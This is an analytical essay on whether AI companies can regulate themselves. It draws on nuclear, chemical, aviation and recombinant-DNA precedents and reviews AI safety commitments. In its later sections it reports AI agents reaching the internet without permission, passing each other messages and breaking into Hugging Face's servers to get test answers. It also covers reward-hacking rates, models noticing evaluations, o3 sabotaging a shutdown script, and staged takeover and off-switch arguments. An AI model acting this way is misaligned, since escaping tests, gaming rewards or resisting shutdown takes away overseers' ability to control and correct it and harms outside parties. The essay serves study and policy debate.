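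where the reportable quantity is the size of accidental spill that triggers emergency action under federal law. It is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counts as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol. They then estimated how much a facility of the same size in the same line of business would normally emit, and measured how far above or below that level each facility was.

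Companies in Responsible Care were dirtier than others in the same line of business when the programme began. Afterwards they improved no faster than companies outside it, and in some estimates they improved more slowly. The industry's total emissions fell by nearly half over the period, but the companies that began improving faster after 1990 were mostly ones that had not joined, so the overall fall is weak evidence for self-regulation.

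The evidence that members improved more slowly is weaker than the evidence that they improved no faster. The slower improvement disappeared when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, and members may also have reported their early emissions more honestly. The programme also covered matters other than emissions, such as emergency planning, which the data don't measure.

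King and Lenox think that companies used membership to hide poor performance. When any company can join, bad performers have more reason to do so because they have more to hide. Outsiders then find it harder to tell them from careful companies, and the bad performers face less pressure to improve. The same could happen with an AI accord that every company signs and nobody checks.

They also point out that pollution harmed the companies themselves only by damaging their reputation. A fishing community that overfishes will go hungry whatever people think of it, but a trade association can repair its members' reputation without reducing their emissions. INPO avoids the temptation to do the same by staying out of public and political campaigns for nuclear power.

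The chemical association eventually accepted part of the criticism. By 2002 it had replaced the codes with a new management system and added a compulsory security programme with third-party verification, according to Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, King cites a government report that credits his and Lenox's research with helping reform the programme. The reform depended on public data that the companies had not released by choice.

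### When factories keep their promises

Some factories have promised to look for their own violations of environmental law, report them and fix them, usually in return for lower penalties. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) studied which American industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act kept such promises between 1993 and 2003. Facilities were more likely to follow through if regulators closely watched them and their competitors. They were less likely to if they had made the promise under an explicit threat of punishment or had a poor record of obeying the law.

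The finding about threats is compatible with the theory that companies restrain themselves to prevent a law, because a threat of regulation can lead a company to make a promise without leading it to keep it. A factory that signs up to escape punishment has what it wanted as soon as it signs, while one that volunteers is more likely to have managers who care about the rules. Somebody therefore still has to check promises made under threat. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can be useful but can't replace ordinary enforcement. The result for poor compliers is a good reason to agree, since those are the companies the public most needs to restrain.

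### Boeing and the 737 MAX

American aviation has always combined self-regulation with government oversight. The FAA has to certify each new aircraft, but it has long let manufacturers' own engineers do much of the work on its behalf. These engineers know the aircraft better than anyone in government, and for decades the arrangement seemed to work well. Between the 1950s and 1991, the number of flights rose at least tenfold while major accidents fell from 14 or 15 a year to four or five.

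By the time Boeing developed the 737 MAX, about 1,500 of its employees were doing this work, and the FAA office that supervised them had a few dozen staff. Boeing was under pressure from Airbus, which had begun selling a more efficient rival. It wanted airlines to fly the new aircraft without expensive simulator training for pilots, and had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million per plane if the training was required.

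The MAX had new software, MCAS, that could push the nose down automatically when a single sensor indicated that the aircraft was climbing too steeply. Boeing made the software more powerful late in development without making sure that the FAA engineers certifying it understood the change. In a simulator, one of Boeing's test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake. Federal guidelines are based on pilots responding within four, but the law did not require Boeing to tell the FAA about the test, according to Business Jet Traveler. The magazine also reports that a Boeing engineer acting for the FAA raised concerns inside the company in 2016 but did not pass them on to the agency.

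Faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people. Between the crashes, the FAA estimated that without a software fix, the MAX might have 15 more fatal accidents over the fleet's lifetime, but it let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on one.

House investigators blamed Boeing's engineers and managers, along with "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA" (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report*, 2020). The Transportation Department's inspector general reached a similar conclusion about the FAA in *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* (2021). In December 2020, Congress required manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information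 and gave the FAA more say over which of their employees could act on its behalf.

Boeing lost billions of dollars and the use of its best-selling jet, as Levin (2020) reported in *Boeing crashes were the "horrific culmination" of multiple mistakes, House report says*. It had the strong commercial reason for caution that Sacks thinks will discipline AI companies, because it could foresee this kind of accident and would certainly have to pay for one. Its managers still took the risk. The crashes also show that a regulator with legal powers may not be enough. The FAA could have refused to certify the MAX or grounded it after the first crash, but it depended on Boeing for much of its information.

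### The pause in recombinant DNA research

Biologists restrained themselves before anyone had been hurt. In the early 1970s they learned to join DNA from different species, and some feared that an altered bacterium might escape from a laboratory and spread disease. In July 1974, Paul Berg of Stanford and ten colleagues published a letter in which they asked scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. The first would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the second would insert DNA from animal viruses into bacteria. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied.

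About 140 people, mostly scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 to decide what should replace the pause. They agreed to match precautions to the estimated risk of each experiment. Low-risk work could go ahead in an ordinary laboratory, while riskier work needed sealed facilities and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. Scientists would still postpone the most dangerous experiments.

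In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most American biomedical research, turned these ideas into detailed guidelines. A scientist who broke them could lose federal money, as Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, did after he treated two patients abroad with recombinant DNA in 1980 without the necessary approval. Private companies did not have to follow the guidelines unless they took NIH money, although many said they would. Members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills to extend the rules to everyone, but none passed. As experiments accumulated without causing disease, the NIH relaxed its requirements.

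This is the best precedent for a voluntary pause by AI companies, because scientists gave up promising work in response to a warning. But they sacrificed little, since the pause lasted about seven months and covered a few experiments in a field with almost no products to sell. Genentech, the first big company to use the technique, opened in 1976. Most of the scientists involved also depended on the same few public funders, which could soon enforce what the scientists had agreed.

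The absence of an outbreak doesn't prove that the rules worked either, since the experiments turned out to be much less dangerous than feared. A careless laboratory that secretly ignored the pause would probably have caused no harm, whereas an AI company that did the same might cause the disaster the others had paused to prevent.

Senator Edward Kennedy complained that scientists alone had decided to impose the moratorium and then to lift it. The scientists concentrated on laboratory accidents and mostly left out biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes, which many other people would have wanted to discuss.

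### Which conditions AI companies meet

The small number of companies favours self-regulation in AI. In 2010 only 26 companies ran all of America's nuclear plants, so their chief executives could meet in one room and knew who was doing badly. Responsible Care, by contrast, had about 160 members. The White House accord has only six, so a frontier company would find it hard to hide among the others. But the accord doesn't include Chinese developers, and falling training costs could soon bring newcomers into the industry.

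AI companies also share a reputation to some extent, but chemical companies' shared reputation did not make Responsible Care effective. Lenox (2004) explains in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* that each company is tempted to let the others do the work. A shared reputation is a better explanation of why an industry starts a programme than of whether its members will obey it.

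The chemical programme lacked inspection by people who could punish companies. King and Lenox suggest giving that job to "informed outsiders", who know enough to judge a company and have no stake in protecting it. The utilities paid for INPO's inspectors and lent many of them, so they were not outsiders in this sense. They were effective because their findings reached an insurer that could raise premiums and a regulator, the NRC, that could close the plant. The embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit might learn as much about a company as INPO's inspectors do about a plant, but their findings will not have the same force unless someone with power over the company has to act on them.

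The NRC could already close plants when the utilities founded INPO, but no American agency has comparable legal power over frontier AI models. The EU's AI Act, enforceable since August, comes closer. An AI regulator would also need enough experts of its own to notice when a company was withholding something, as the 737 MAX case made clear. INPO has always worked alongside a strong regulator, although defenders of self-regulation sometimes present it as an alternative to one.

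Competition is the greatest disadvantage AI companies face in regulating themselves. King and Lenox observe that government regulation limited competition among nuclear utilities when INPO began. A utility that closed a reactor for repairs lost money, but its customers couldn't switch to a less careful utility. An AI company that pauses may lose customers to a rival, and may also fear that the rival will build superintelligence first. Utilities could therefore share their safety methods with little competitive disadvantage. Ellis, a former head of INPO, lists its exclusive focus on safety among the reasons for its success. Companies can support such a body more easily when they aren't competing for customers, as Boeing and Airbus were when safety suffered.

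Inspectors also need to know what to look for. INPO's inspectors can compare a plant with dozens of similar ones that have run for decades. King and Lenox had reports of toxic emissions from thousands of factories. Nobody has a comparable measure of whether a very capable model will stay under control, and a model might behave well in a test only because it detects the test. An AI industry body with INPO's powers could still enforce good computer security, incident reporting and limits on what models may do inside a company, since inspectors can check these today.

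The nuclear, chemical and aviation industries learned from accidents they survived. Utilities founded INPO after Three Mile Island, chemical companies adopted Responsible Care after Bhopal, and Congress changed aircraft certification after two crashes. Thousands of people died at Bhopal, but the rest of the world could still write new rules. The most important difference with AI is that nobody could do this after a permanent loss of control.

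AI may have an accident like Three Mile Island, frightening enough to change the industry but small enough to recover from. The attack on Hugging Face in 2026 has already had some of that effect, since it helped persuade Amodei to call for a slowdown. But an industry can learn from smaller failures only if they come before the largest one and resemble it. Nuclear engineers could take apart the damaged reactor at Three Mile Island to find out what had gone wrong, but no one would be able to carry out such an investigation if an AI system's first serious attempt to escape control succeeded.

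## What AI companies have promised and what they have done

Leading AI companies made joint safety promises to governments in July 2023, May 2024 and September 2026. None of these promises came with a penalty for breaking it, so the companies' conduct since then is the most direct evidence of how well they regulate themselves.

### The White House commitments of 2023

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight promises to President Biden's White House in July 2023. Eight more companies joined them in September, and Apple the following July. They said they would test their models for dangers, with help from outsiders, and share what they learned about risks with governments and each other. They also promised to protect their model weights from theft, reward people who reported flaws, help the public recognise AI-generated content, and publish what their models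 could and could not do. Finally, they promised to study AI's risks to society and to develop AI for problems such as cancer and climate change.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned these promises into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company restricts which employees can reach its model weights. The team looked for answers in what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every answer separately and agreed on 76% of them, and the whole team settled the rest. A company's score was the share of the 30 questions for which it had published enough evidence of a "yes".

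OpenAI had the highest score, with 25 out of 30 (83%). Apple had the lowest, with 4 (13%), and the average was 53%. All 16 companies had described what their models could do, which also helps to sell them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had formal arrangements to share non-public information with the government. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of them scored zero and the average was 17%. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, but it could be no higher than 20.8% if 11 companies scored zero and nobody scored more than two thirds.)

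A low score doesn't prove that a company broke its promises, because the companies had agreed to publish information under only one of the eight commitments. They also have good reason to keep secret how they protect their model weights. Other scores are probably too high. The average for labelling AI-generated content was 92%, partly because companies that make no audio or images automatically got full marks. Wang and colleagues also gave Meta credit for working with child-protection groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation. The safest conclusion is that 17 months after the first companies signed, the public could confirm only about half of what the companies had promised. The White House had set up no way to monitor the rest.

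The promises also depended on political attention. After Trump won the 2024 election, reporters asked all 16 companies whether they would keep their promises. Only a handful explicitly said yes, and Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment, according to FedScoop's *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here*.

### The Seoul commitments of 2024

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including Musk's xAI, Mistral of France and China's Zhipu (now Z.ai), signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to define in it what level of risk it would consider intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below that level. These commitments went much further than the promises of 2023, because keeping them might require a company to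 give up a valuable product.

Some signatories still had no complete framework by June 2026. Z.ai had not published one, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), and xAI's had no procedure for deciding whether to release a model that crossed its limits. The larger companies published detailed frameworks, but Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all since weakened or abandoned the most demanding part, a pledge to pause on their own if a model came too close to a danger threshold. Anthropic dropped its pledge in February.

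For the index, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators of responsible conduct, using public documents and the companies' answers to a survey. The table compares the grades with the promises each company had made by then. "Existential safety" covers companies' plans for keeping very capable AI under control.

| Company | 2023 promises (score from Wang and colleagues) | Seoul commitments | Overall grade, July 2026 | Existential safety |
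|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Signed (80%) | Signed | C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | Signed (83%) | Signed | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | Signed (77%, as Google) | Signed | C | D |
| Meta | Signed (67%) | Signed | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | Not signed | Signed | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not signed | Not signed | D- | F |
| xAI | Not signed | Signed | F | F |
| DeepSeek | Not signed | Not signed | F | F |
| Mistral | Not signed | Signed | F | F |

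The four companies that signed both sets of promises have the best grades. But they were already among the largest and most closely watched developers, which could explain both their signatures and their grades. The three companies that signed only in Seoul have grades about as bad as those of the two that signed neither. Nine companies are too few to prove much, but signing in Seoul did not guarantee good safety practices.

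The grades also depend partly on judgement. The Future of Life Institute campaigns against developing superintelligence, and each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator. A more lenient panel might have given Anthropic a B. The companies' withdrawn pledges would be harder to explain away, because anyone can compare the old documents with the new ones.

Mistral's last place is weak evidence that law doesn't help either. The company is based in the European Union, which has the strictest AI law, but the experts considered evidence only up to June 3, 2026, and the EU could not enforce its rules for general-purpose models until August.

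### AI agents that attacked outside systems

In 2023 the companies promised to test whether their models could break into computer systems. OpenAI was running such tests in July 2026 when its AI agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company had relaxed the models' safeguards to find out how capable they were. OpenAI was therefore keeping one of its promises, but the promises did not specify how securely it had to run the tests.

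OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents earlier. In late May, one of its teams noticed agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet, neither of which the company had allowed. A monitoring tool raised an alarm on June 27, but the staff on call let the test continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). After the agents caused an outage in early July, OpenAI's security team repaired the system and restarted the tests without understanding how closely the agents had been working together.

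Within days, agents had broken into Hugging Face to find answers to test questions they could not solve. They ran their own code on 41 of its servers and copied four private code repositories. They also got into OpenAI's research systems. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16. OpenAI's monitoring detected the agents in its systems on July 19, and its investigators linked them to the Hugging Face intrusion the next day. OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack on July 21, about eight weeks after its staff had first seen the agents misbehave.

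Once OpenAI understood what had happened, it was fairly open about it. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face's chief executive praised OpenAI's help with the investigation. In August OpenAI published a detailed technical report, admitting that it could have responded earlier and that its training may have rewarded similar behaviour. It isolated the model that had led the attack, delayed its most advanced training runs, tightened the separation between test systems and the internet, and spent more on monitoring.

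Anthropic and Meta disclosed incidents of their own in the following weeks. Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models entered other organisations' systems without permission during tests, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Google later made a similar disclosure. The four companies had evidently underestimated what their agents could do, and in each case the agents acted without the company's knowledge.

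Nobody knows how many such incidents there have been. OpenAI's systems were involved in about a dozen known cases of worrying behaviour, more than any other company's, including some attempts to breach US government agencies' websites. Part of the difference may be that some companies have searched their records more thoroughly and so found more cases. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who now leads the AI Futures Project, blamed OpenAI's poor security and careless training, but added that its rivals were not much better.

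The companies' disclosures also came only after Hugging Face had found an intruder. If the agents had chosen a victim with weaker defences, the public might have learned about this much later. Altman and Amodei seem to recognise the problem, since they asked the United Nations Security Council in September for better disclosure of incidents. Writing for the Future of Life Institute, which he heads, Aguirre (2026) concluded more harshly in *Statement* that the companies had already lost control of their products and could not be trusted to regulate themselves. The first claim is too strong by most researchers' definitions of loss of control, because OpenAI did stop the agents. But this took weeks, and the agents were much less capable than a superintelligence would be.

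### Warnings inside OpenAI

Months before the attack, two OpenAI employees raised concerns with executives that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests, according to emails seen by The New York Times. Executives replied that the tests had to be done as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time, according to the newspaper's report, which DT Next reprinted as *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*. The employees said the company took no extra precautions.

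The emails are strong evidence that the employees gave the warning. The claim that nothing changed depends more on the employees' own accounts, which they gave anonymously. An OpenAI spokesman said the company took all such concerns seriously, but recognised "a need to move faster" on security. Better monitoring might not have prevented the attack, since staff saw some of the warning signs and misjudged them.

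Still, the executives' reply is a clear example of putting a release schedule ahead of caution. In 2023 OpenAI had promised to empower its trust and safety teams. Wang and colleagues could not find enough evidence that the company had kept this promise, and they reached the same result on four more of their 30 questions.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

The Accord that six companies signed on September 29, 2026 was the White House's response to the summer's incidents. Amodei, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed it alongside Trump. They agreed that companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of protection, which Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary* quotes in full:

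1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do and how well aligned they are, especially for cyber, biological and chemical threats. The controls should also ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
2. An internal team that checks whether these controls work and gets problems fixed.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator who independently checks the same controls.
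4. An independent committee of the board that receives all of these reports and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. They accepted that it might eventually "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

The outside auditor and the board committee improve on the earlier promises because they give somebody the job of checking whether the company does what it said. The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme had no outside checks at first. But the Accord carries no penalties, as PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign Safety Pact With No Teeth* (2026) points out. It also sets no common method of testing and appoints no common auditor, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so each company can presumably choose its own. None of the four layers obliges a company to publish the auditor's findings or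 to hold back a dangerous model. On holding back dangerous models, the Accord asks for less than the companies promised in Seoul.

At first the Accord had no deadlines either. The White House announced some on December 3, after meeting the six signatories. Each company is to form its internal team, hire its external auditor and announce how it will put the internal controls in place by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum standards for those controls by January 31, 2027. The companies "will aim to" have their board committees meet by the same January date to review compliance, according to CNA (2026). The deadlines will make it easy to check whether a company has hired an auditor, but not whether the auditor had enough time and access to find anything. An auditor who starts at the end of December will have only a month before the committees meet.

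Basu reported that Amodei called the Accord only "a start". Lina Khan, who led the Federal Trade Commission under Biden, called technology companies' attempts to regulate themselves "a proven failure", according to ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026).

### Whether the Federal Trade Commission could enforce a promise

Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but a company that breaks it might also break the law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, can act against companies that deceive their customers. If a company advertised that an independent auditor checked its models but had not hired one, the FTC would have a good case.

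Most of the Accord would be much harder to enforce this way. The FTC has to show that a claim is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them. A promise of "robust" controls is so vague that a company could argue that almost any controls met it. A company could also announce that it was withdrawing from the Accord, and nobody could then say it was misleading them.

Even if the FTC wins its case, it usually cannot fine a company for a first deception of this kind. It obtains an order that forbids further deception, and the company risks large fines if it breaks the order. Facebook accepted such an order over its privacy promises in 2012, and in 2019 it paid $5 billion for violating it. A seven-year delay would be far too long in a case about a dangerous AI model, though it may be acceptable in one about privacy.

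The FTC seems willing to use its powers. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has opened an investigation into several leading AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices, according to the law firm Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). The agency can force executives to testify and hand over documents, which may reveal more about the summer's incidents than the companies have published. However, the administration told the FTC in its July 2025 AI plan to review earlier investigations that might "unduly burden AI innovation". Since then, the agency has continued to pursue false claims about AI products but has done less about what the products can do, according to Holland & Knight's *A Look At The FTC's Current Approach To AI Regulation*. It is therefore less likely to act against a company that never promised a safeguard than against one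 that lies about a safeguard.

### How often models cheat

The Accord's promise that models will not hack other systems is about results, and outsiders can partly test it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were reward hacking, meaning they looked for a way to score well without doing the task as intended. In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan published figures on how often different companies' models do this.

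OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google all signed the same Accord, but their models cheated at very different rates, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs across 25 scenarios. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1%, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

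A low rate can still lead to frequent cheating. If an agent has a 0.8% chance of cheating each time it gets an opportunity, and each opportunity is independent, the chance that it cheats at least once in 100 opportunities is

1 − 0.992<sup>100</sup> ≈ 55%

At a rate of 4.1%, it is more than 98%. Gray Swan therefore thinks companies should aim for a rate very close to zero, according to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*.

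Cheating rates depend heavily on the test. On CheatBench, a benchmark from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest rate, at 11%. Muse Spark 1.3 had the next lowest, at 39%, while Gemini's rate was 75% and Grok's was 78%, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'*. Claude cheated much less than Grok on both tests.

Britain's AI Security Institute had found smaller differences in July. It ran each model 475 times on cybersecurity tasks, and every model cheated. The rate was 12.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 9.1% for Claude 4.7 Opus, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. The institute also found that the models, when asked afterwards, described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, so an auditor hired under the Accord could not rely on asking a model whether it had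 followed the rules.

The tests may also make models look better than they are. Recent models can detect when they are being evaluated and change their behaviour, as *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* notes. But even if the exact rates are unreliable, the gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is too large to ignore. OpenAI's and Anthropic's results suggest that companies can already reduce cheating a great deal. Gray Swan's co-founder, Zico Kolter, hopes that publishing the figures will start a race to the top, which is plausible here because customers don't want agents that fake their work.

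### Models held back and evaluators let in

The best evidence for self-regulation is that companies have sometimes held back models they could have sold. In August, OpenAI delayed the release of its Astra model while it reviewed its safety practices. On September 28, it halted the rollout of another new model over safety concerns, according to AP. This was apparently GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI announced that it would not release that model at all, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视，模型突破测试环境攻击Hugging Face等机构* (2026), a Chinese account of The New York Times' report. No law required the company to cancel it.

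The decision probably hurt OpenAI, which held its annual developer conference the next day, when a new model would have attracted the most attention. But the setback was short, since the cancelled model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, was available by early December. Gray Swan found a low rate of cheating in GPT-6.2, which suggests that the wait may have been worthwhile, although nobody has published comparable figures for the cancelled model.

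Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who helped grade the companies for the Future of Life Institute, said in July that they were planning to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". OpenAI's decision in September counts against the strongest reading of that remark. But it doesn't establish that OpenAI would do the same under less pressure, because the company had just suffered the industry's most embarrassing safety failure and Alabama's attorney general had sent it a subpoena.

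Companies have also published much that the law did not require. By the end of 2024, when the United States had no general law on frontier models, several companies were releasing the results of their safety tests. The Future of Life Institute praises Anthropic for publishing the instructions it gives to its models, and OpenAI for its regular reports on people who misuse ChatGPT. Some of this information is embarrassing to the companies. OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face attack gave critics most of the evidence they now use against OpenAI.

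Outsiders have had more access than they would have a few years ago. After the attack, two research nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, did their own investigation into why the models had misbehaved and published it on the same day as OpenAI's report. The security company CrowdStrike advised OpenAI on its inquiry. In June, Trump ordered the creation of a voluntary programme in which the government examines frontier models before release, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026).

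However, OpenAI invited the investigators in after the damage was done, and the value of their work depends on how much the company let them see. A company with more to hide could have refused to let them in. The embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised would already be inside the company when something went wrong, so they would be useful even if they found nothing new at first.

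### What companies might have done anyway

A company that keeps a promise might have done the same thing without one. OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, for nine months in 2019 because it feared misuse. Before it released GPT-4 in March 2023, it asked more than 50 outside experts to test the model and published a report on the dangers. It did both before AI companies made their first promises to the White House. FedScoop reported that the 2023 promises also covered many things the companies were probably already working on, and AP noted the same about the Accord.

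The promises may still have had some effect. Google and Salesforce published updates on how they were meeting the 2023 commitments, which they might not have done otherwise. A public promise also gives employees, journalists and researchers a standard to hold a company to, as Wang and colleagues did when they scored companies on the eight commitments. The Seoul deadline may have led some companies to write safety frameworks sooner.

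This effect is hard to separate from the effect of law. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller frameworks in 2026 as American and European legal deadlines approached. California, New York and the European Union now require some of what companies used to do by choice, so a framework published today is weaker evidence of voluntary restraint than one published in 2023.

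Companies have mostly kept their promises to describe their products or publish research, but they have done badly on the clearest test, which is a promise that requires them to give up something they want to keep. Four companies weakened their pledges to pause when those pledges became more likely to matter, and OpenAI's executives put a release date ahead of a warning about monitoring. OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is the main exception, but it is hard to credit to a promise, because the Accord did not require it and the company had already weakened its pledge to pause.

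The public record is missing both successes and failures. A company may abandon a dangerous model without announcing it, or may fail to notice or report an incident. But companies have good reason to publicise their restraint, especially when they are asking for the public's trust, and to keep quiet about their failures, so the missing cases are more likely to be failures than successes.

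## How humanity could lose the ability to set the terms

Broken promises would matter less if governments could always impose binding rules later. People who warn against waiting think a time may come when no government can. This worry dates back almost to the first computers.

### From Turing to OpenAI

Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, predicted in a 1951 talk that once machines began to think, they would soon "outstrip our feeble powers". He said people should expect the machines to take control at some stage. In a radio broadcast the same year, he mentioned turning off the power "at strategic moments" to keep machines subservient, but he didn't explain how people might lose the ability to do so.

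In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) argued that people could lose control of a machine simply because they are slower than it is. He cited checkers programs that learned, after 10 to 20 hours of play, to beat their programmers. People may be able to work out what such a machine is doing, but only after it has finished. Wiener compared them to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles work but who can't stand up because his body doesn't tell him where his limbs are. An off switch is similarly useless to someone who doesn't know when to press it. The owner of a factory programmed to make as many bottles as possible might go bankrupt before he learned that he should have stopped it six months earlier.

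In a 1965 paper, the British mathematician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that would far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine, which could design an even better one. History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* traces the idea of the technological singularity to this paper. Good thought the machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, as long as it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Even so, his paper began with the claim that human survival depended on building the machine early, although in 1998 he wrote that he suspected "survival" should be "extinction".

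The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that the loss would be permanent. A system with the wrong goals would have reason to behave well while people could still correct it, and to stop once they couldn't. It would then prevent anyone from replacing it or changing its goals, so humanity would have only one chance to get the first superintelligence right. Bostrom thought people's one advantage was that they get to build it.

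OpenAI made a less dramatic version of the argument in September 2026. Its president, Greg Brockman, had written of a "defenders window", a limited period in which frontier AI can help defenders strengthen critical systems before powerful means of attack become widespread. Lehane applies the idea to legislators, who he thinks have a similar period in which to establish safeguards. He asked Congress to pass mandatory safety rules before it adjourned, and endorsed four California bills, some of which OpenAI had not supported before its models' recent jump in capabilities. His argument is closer to Wiener's than to Bostrom's, because it requires only that institutions react too slowly.

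### What control consists of

To control an AI system, people need to be able to do at least five things:

- understand the system well enough to notice when something is wrong
- correct it, by retraining it or restricting what it can do
- shut it down, including any copies
- do without it afterwards
- make its owners obey the law.

People can lose one of these abilities and keep the others. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI could have shut down its agents before they attacked Hugging Face, but its staff didn't understand what the agents were doing. A hospital might have a system that follows instructions and has a working off switch, but be unable to turn it off because nobody on the staff can still do the system's job. A government might know what is wrong with a model but have no way to make a foreign company fix it.

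### Systems that resist correction

The best-known way to lose control requires a system that is both capable and misaligned. It has four steps:

1. Training gives the system a goal its developers didn't intend, and they don't notice.
2. The system becomes able to make long plans and to recognise that people might correct it.
3. It avoids correction, because correction would keep it from reaching its goal.
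4. It gains enough copies, money or human helpers that people can no longer stop it.

The third step doesn't require a survival instinct. As Stuart Russell likes to point out, a robot can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. He and three colleagues at Berkeley worked out in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) when a machine would leave its off switch alone. A robot is considering an action that is worth U to its owner, but doesn't know what U is. It can act at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or propose the action and let the owner decide. If the owner knows U and allows only actions that are worth more than 0, then

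value of letting the owner decide = E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

where E means the average over everything the robot thinks possible. Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that U is 10 and a 40% chance that it is −10. If it acts at once, it expects 6 − 4 = 2. If it lets the owner decide, it expects 6, because the owner will stop the harmful action. The robot does better by leaving the switch alone.

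Now suppose the robot is certain that U is 10. The owner's decision can no longer improve the result, and if the owner wrongly stops one good action in ten, letting him decide is worth only 9 on average, so the robot has a reason to disable the switch. A machine that doubts whether it knows what people want is therefore easier to correct than one that is sure. But nobody yet knows how to reliably give a frontier model that kind of doubt.

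There is some evidence for the third step. In 2025 Palisade Research, a nonprofit, gave OpenAI's o3 model a series of simple maths problems and warned it partway through that its computer would shut down. The model sabotaged the shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs. When Palisade told it to allow the shutdown, it still sabotaged the script in 7 of 100. Because the instruction made such a large difference, the model was probably trying to finish its work rather than to survive. That is only partly reassuring, since a more capable system that aimed only to finish its work could be just as hard to stop as one trying to survive.

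The fourth step has no precedent. People stopped the agents that attacked outside companies in 2026. As long as people can stop a system, they can retrain or delete it. Disasters such as floods don't resist repair efforts, but after the fourth step, the system would keep working against anyone who tried to regain control, so recovery might be impossible.

### Dependence on AI

People could also lose control of AI systems that do exactly what their owners ask. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, begin by asking why economies and governments serve people as well as they do. Voting and consumer choice are part of the answer, but they think a larger part is that companies need workers and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to pay for labour for over a century. If AI could do almost all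 of this work better and more cheaply, people would gradually lose their leverage:

1. Companies replace workers with AI because their competitors do. Wages may rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete, so the early years could look like a success.
2. People have less to spend, and strikes lose their force.
3. Governments raise more of their revenue from AI companies' profits and less from people's earnings, which gives them less reason to educate people or listen to them.
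4. Armies and police forces automate, so there are fewer soldiers and officers who might refuse an order to shoot at a crowd.

Suppose a government gets 80% of its revenue from taxes on people's work. If a quarter of workers go on strike, it loses 20% of its revenue and probably has to negotiate. If taxes on work have fallen to 4% of revenue, the same strike costs the government 1%.

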